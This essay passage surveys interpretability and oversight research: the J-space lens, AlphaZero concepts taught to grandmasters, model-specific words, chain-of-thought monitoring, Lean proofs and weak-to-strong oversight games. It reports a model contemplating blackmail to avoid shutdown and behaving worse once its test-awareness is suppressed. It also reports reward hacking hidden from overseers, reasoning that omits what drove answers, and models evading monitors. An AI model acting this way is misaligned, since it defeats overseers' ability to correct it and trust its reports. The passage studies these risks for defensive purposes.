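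The procedure has worked less well beyond language. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applied it to 16 models to find units that handle mathematics or reasoning about other people's beliefs, then compared the effect of removing those units with that of removing the least active units or random ones. Removing the least active units sometimes reduced performance more than removing the selected ones, and removing "mathematics" units often impaired social reasoning more than removing "social" units did. A unit that responds strongly during a task may therefore contribute little to it, as was the case with the microprocessor's transistors.

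Neuroscience supplied two things here: a well-tested set of sentences and made-up words, and a reason to expect that language might have its own units. The comparison itself is simple enough for a programmer to invent. It also requires someone to decide in advance which ability to look for, whereas the Jacobian lens can reveal a concept that nobody was looking for.

### Access and experience

Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it feels like to be in a state. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found several features of access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

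The replies differ mainly over how access relates to subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache think that nothing will be left to explain once scientists understand access in enough detail. They see many ingredients of consciousness in Claude, but stress that it lacks a body, has no lasting memory of its conversations and shows little activity of its own between inputs. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the insides of language models. They remain highly uncertain whether Claude feels anything, because theories that explain which human brain states are conscious may leave out conditions that all humans meet and a computer doesn't, such as being alive.

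The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* rejects the approach and calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". The J-space's definition is open to this objection. Scientists usually check a measure of consciousness against what people report, but the J-space consists of whatever the model is ready to report, so the two can hardly differ. The essay also questions whether the paper will ever go through peer review, and warns that experiments on language models are hard to control.

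The objection to the definition is a reason not to use the J-space to detect experience. It doesn't affect the finding that replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs Claude gives, which would be just as useful to someone certain that Claude feels nothing.

### What a model considers but doesn't say

Developers would like to know what a model is considering before it acts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test.

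The researchers then removed the directions for words of this second kind. Afterwards, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. A developer who looked only at the original behaviour would have overestimated the model's safety.

The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer, even when the question had nothing to do with either. The lens didn't show these words in a normal model, and the logit lens didn't find them in the deceptive one. In a favourable review, *No Space Like J-Space* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says the work "feels like a major advance in our understanding of LLMs".

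These results justify using the lens to choose which records people should read. It takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so developers could run it on far more text than people could read. But the lens shows which concepts are active without showing how they are related, so "blackmail" might appear because the model is planning it, rejecting it or considering the risk that someone else will do it. Before acting on such a word, a developer would have to know how often it appears in harmless conversations and run other tests.

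The absence of a warning is even less informative, because routine tasks can bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues caution that misbehaviour might bypass it too if the model has practised it enough.

Developers might also be tempted to train a model until its J-space looks good. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit that software bugs had been fabricated, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space, and removing their directions raised the score to 0.22, so the new concepts did improve its behaviour. But if developers rewarded a model directly for having such words in its J-space, Yudkowsky's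 warning about training against a detector would apply, and the model might learn to keep the words there while forming its plans elsewhere.

The lens also has a limited vocabulary, because each direction corresponds to a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, as two words that a person has to combine. A plan based on an idea that people have no word for would be much harder to recognise.

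## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

In 2016 the program AlphaGo won a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. People still discuss the move, but nobody has worked out what general idea, if any, lay behind it.

The argument from the capability gap generalises from such cases. An AI system that surpasses people may do so by using concepts they lack. If so, an explanation in familiar terms will leave out what matters, and people will need augmentation before they can judge the system's decisions. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* raises the same worry about science, where AI systems may come to express their findings in concepts that don't match ours and in forms that suit other AI systems better than human researchers.

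This argument assumes that people can't learn the missing concepts with the brains they have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became much better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is and who will win, and a search program uses these estimates to explore sequences of moves.

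*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network's activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people don't have.

### A concept as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Knowing what a beak is, for example, helps someone recognise birds. They represent a concept in the network as a list of numbers *v*, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying each unit's activity *z* by its number and adding the results gives a score, *v*·*z*, for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

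Nobody can label examples of a concept that nobody knows, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices as labels. From a given position, the search program produces one preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that the preferred line has more of some concept, and had a computer solve

minimise Σ|*v*ᵢ| such that *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. Minimising the sum makes most of the numbers in *v* zero, as the penalty in sparse coding does. This optimisation problem is convex, so the computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than similar ones.

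Suppose a layer has three units. Their activities are (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1) on the preferred line, and (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 2, 1) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the preferred line scores of 2 and 3 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 1. The direction (1, −1, 0) also separates the lines, but it uses two units where one is enough, so the computer chooses the first. (A working program must also require some minimum difference between the scores. Otherwise a *v* made entirely of zeros would meet the conditions.)

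A plan may also aim to prevent something, in which case the researchers reverse the inequality. If two lines are about equally good, AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers leave such pairs out. They compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off at several moves, which makes *v* less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

The researchers first checked the method on concepts people already know. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the conditions held in 99% of the cases kept back for testing for concepts about which pieces are on the board, and in 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. Increasing the network's activity along a known concept's direction could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions to choose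 moves.

### Selecting concepts that are new and teachable

To find advanced ideas, the researchers took two versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training and picked positions where the two versions chose different moves. The better version's expected score against the other was about 68%, a large difference at that level. These positions produced many candidate concepts, but most were useless for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others were already familiar.

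The first filter selected concepts that could be taught. For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred line depends on the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. In the examples they present, students learned much more from the prototypes. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

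The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity. In the layer they mainly studied, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the human games 7,857, so AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something extra. They then scored each concept:

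novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The error is how much of *v* is left after approximating it as closely as possible using the main directions in one set of games. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Humans may already have had an idea that gets a high novelty score. Grandmasters may know a plan but rarely get to play it, and the score compares games only as AlphaZero's network represents them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a new concept are often familiar, and that only their combination may be new.

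### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held world championship titles of some kind. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last rounds at random, and never gave the players a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

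| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth player's last score. This seems to be a misprint, since the improvement of 6% printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

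In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop to a good square immediately, and the grandmaster did so. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the solution. For the concept this puzzle illustrates, the player solved none of the four puzzles before study and two of four afterwards.

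Another concept seemed to involve giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. The player rejected a pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that kept Black's extra material. In AlphaZero's line, White allows the rook move and keeps pushing the pawn, because the rook would be badly placed.

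Schut and colleagues suggest that human players rely on general rules, such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety, which affect what they consider. AlphaZero never learned these rules, so it may apply familiar ideas in positions where a person wouldn't think of them.

### How much the chess experiment proves

Four people are a small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the typical error in such an average due to chance) of 0.12. But any set of whole-number changes that matches these counts and this average has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper implies, because the gain is less than three standard errors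 above zero rather than the seven given by the reported figure.

The study also had no control group. The players may have improved because they learned to look for strange moves in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as they did with the student networks.

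The grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show, since they sometimes wrote about AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. But even after studying the concepts, they matched AlphaZero's choice in fewer than half of the puzzles. Someone who can predict fewer than half of a system's decisions is in a poor position to supervise it.

The filters also limit what the result shows about the capability gap. The researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another network, so the players' success doesn't show that people could learn the other 98%. Being filtered out doesn't mean a concept is beyond people either, because many of the excluded concepts were familiar, useless or specific to one position.

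The study does refute the strongest version of the argument, that people can't learn any concept a superhuman system uses unless the system learned it from people. Some grandmasters seem to have learned a little of AlphaZero's chess knowledge from a handful of examples, without implants or altered genes. The researchers also needed no theory of the brain. They chose the strongest players they could find because of an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on education, that learners make progress on tasks just beyond what they can do alone. This also suggests that if a system gets far enough ahead, even the best players may be too far behind to learn from it.

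### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn AlphaZero's concepts from examples because they already know so much about chess. In most fields, people also need words for an AI system's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that these concepts differ from human ones and that people should invent words for them. Calling a pattern inside a network "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them to find out where the two differ.

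One objection is that people can already describe anything in a long enough sentence. Hewitt and colleagues reply that relying on long descriptions would be like discussing buildings without the word "house", and that a short word can be combined with others. Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts without special effort. The researchers answer that the gap between AI's concepts and ours may have narrowed while AI was approaching human ability, but superhuman systems will probably widen it again. They also doubt that a complete map of a network would be enough to understand it, because scientists have mapped a worm's connectome but still can't explain its nervous system.

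They tested their proposal on Google's language model Gemma. They added an invented word and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To find out what Gemma treats as a good answer, they had it write several answers to each of many requests and score them itself. They then trained the new word so that using it to describe the answer they wanted made Gemma more likely to give the highest-scoring answer and less likely to give the lowest-scoring one.

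Gemma scored its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for answers that were "extremely" whatever the word meant, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4. The answers themselves also differed. Gemma wrote an enthusiastic tiramisu recipe when asked for one with the quality, but refused when asked for one without it, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest, so they had learned something about the model's standards by using the word.

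Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple qualities, such as flattery and brevity, asked Gemma to describe each word, and then replaced the word with Gemma's description. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in the answers and the descriptions produced 83%, so ordinary language worked nearly as well. However, people had chosen these qualities and already had names for them, so the experiment didn't test concepts that only a machine has.

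When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, its list strangely included "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. For both models, "lack" evidently has a meaning that it doesn't have for people. Someone reading messages between AI agents could therefore recognise every word and still misunderstand the messages.

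### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. People can read this reasoning without special tools. Writing it out also helps the model, because a transformer can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. On a long problem, it can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. If the model needs to write something down to solve the problem, a reader has a good chance of seeing it.

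Developers already rely on this. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that monitoring its models' reasoning has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. In 2025, several of those researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called this way of overseeing AI valuable but "fragile".

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what decided its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. A reader of the other answers would have seen a plausible argument and missed the real reason. Training doesn't guarantee a complete account, because a model can be rewarded for a good answer even if its reasoning omits something that influenced it. Tools that look inside the model, such as the J-space lens, can sometimes reveal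 what the text leaves out.

In September 2026, OpenAI's tests found a "substantial decrease" (quoted in Gizmodo) in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, although OpenAI says its evidence that such models can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed them to. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were more worried that other companies would go further, until people could not read some models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

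Such a standard would do more for oversight in the next few years than a faster connection between brains and computers, because people can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. It wouldn't solve the problem of missing concepts, because even an accurate chain of thought could depend on an idea that its readers don't have.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

People sometimes don't need to follow the reasoning at all. In February 2026, OpenAI had one of its models attempt ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. An expert may need weeks to check a long proof and still miss a mistake.

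By August, OpenAI had a way around this. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an early version of Astra, each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing problem. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, and people used it to prepare the manuscripts. The model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs.

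A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A fairly small program, the proof checker, examines every step. A sound checker rejects steps that are false or only probably right, no matter who wrote the proof or why. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. Quartz (2026) reports that the files for the ten August results contain no such gaps.

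If the checker works properly, a finished proof guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms, or basic assumptions. People still have to make sure that the author hasn't added a convenient axiom and that the theorem means what they think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who states a theorem about subtraction without knowing this may get a valid proof of something she didn't mean. But a one-page statement is much easier to check than a proof of several hundred pages.

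The checker also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) therefore distinguishes verified findings from understood ones, which members of a field can explain, defend and challenge. Suppose a field verifies 100 results a year and its members understand 80 of them. If AI raises the number verified to 1,000 and people still understand only 80, the share they understand falls from 80% to 8%. The paper recommends that anyone publishing a result found by AI state whether any human can explain why it holds. It accepts that people may put off understanding when a faster result would save many lives.

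A guarantee that a program is safe can be enough, even if nobody understands how the program works. If engineers can state exactly what it must never do, a proof that it never does this is more reliable than an expert's opinion. Checking such a proof requires neither neuroscience nor human augmentation, however intelligent the proof's author is.

Most decisions have no such check because nobody can state precisely what would make them correct. "This medicine won't harm the patient" depends on facts about the patient's body that no set of axioms contains. "This plan is in the company's interest" also depends on what the company should want. A checker could confirm that either conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people would have to decide whether those assumptions are true, and a more capable system could hide a mistake in them.

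A player who doesn't understand AlphaZero's move can also check it by playing on and seeing who wins. This works in chess because losing does little harm and the player can try again many times. It works badly for decisions that take years to show results or that nobody can reverse.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

When work can't be proved correct or tested safely, someone has to judge it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes how judging becomes harder when AI produces material faster than researchers can examine it. To evaluate a contribution, researchers must work out what it assumes, what evidence supports it and how an error in it would affect everything else. If they put this off, they can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which came from the AI. Reading faster would help only partly, since most of the effort goes into connecting the ideas.

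*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a related danger in AI companies, which it calls an oversight gap. As AI does more of the research, its results may use mathematics that people find hard to follow. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. The capability gap can therefore widen as AI systems improve and their supervisors get less practice.

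Developers hope that weaker AI systems can help judge the work of stronger ones. A supervisor doesn't have to be able to produce the work, just as a football referee doesn't have to play as well as the players. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how far this can go by measuring how models of different abilities performed in four games between an overseer and a system that tries to get something past it. They used the results to study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next.

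They considered a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, which in chess means that the stronger player scores about 91% of the points. They estimated that, with the best number of steps in the chain, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game. The rate was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about detecting liars, and 10.0% when the overseer had to find a deliberate flaw in a program. In every game, success became less likely as the gap grew.

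These percentages come from games and fitted curves, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds with a real system. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that success depends heavily on how developers arrange the judging. Developers can require an AI to divide its work into parts that a weaker judge can check, or to provide a formal proof where one is possible. They can also forbid actions that neither method can check, but they would then lose some of what a more capable system could do.
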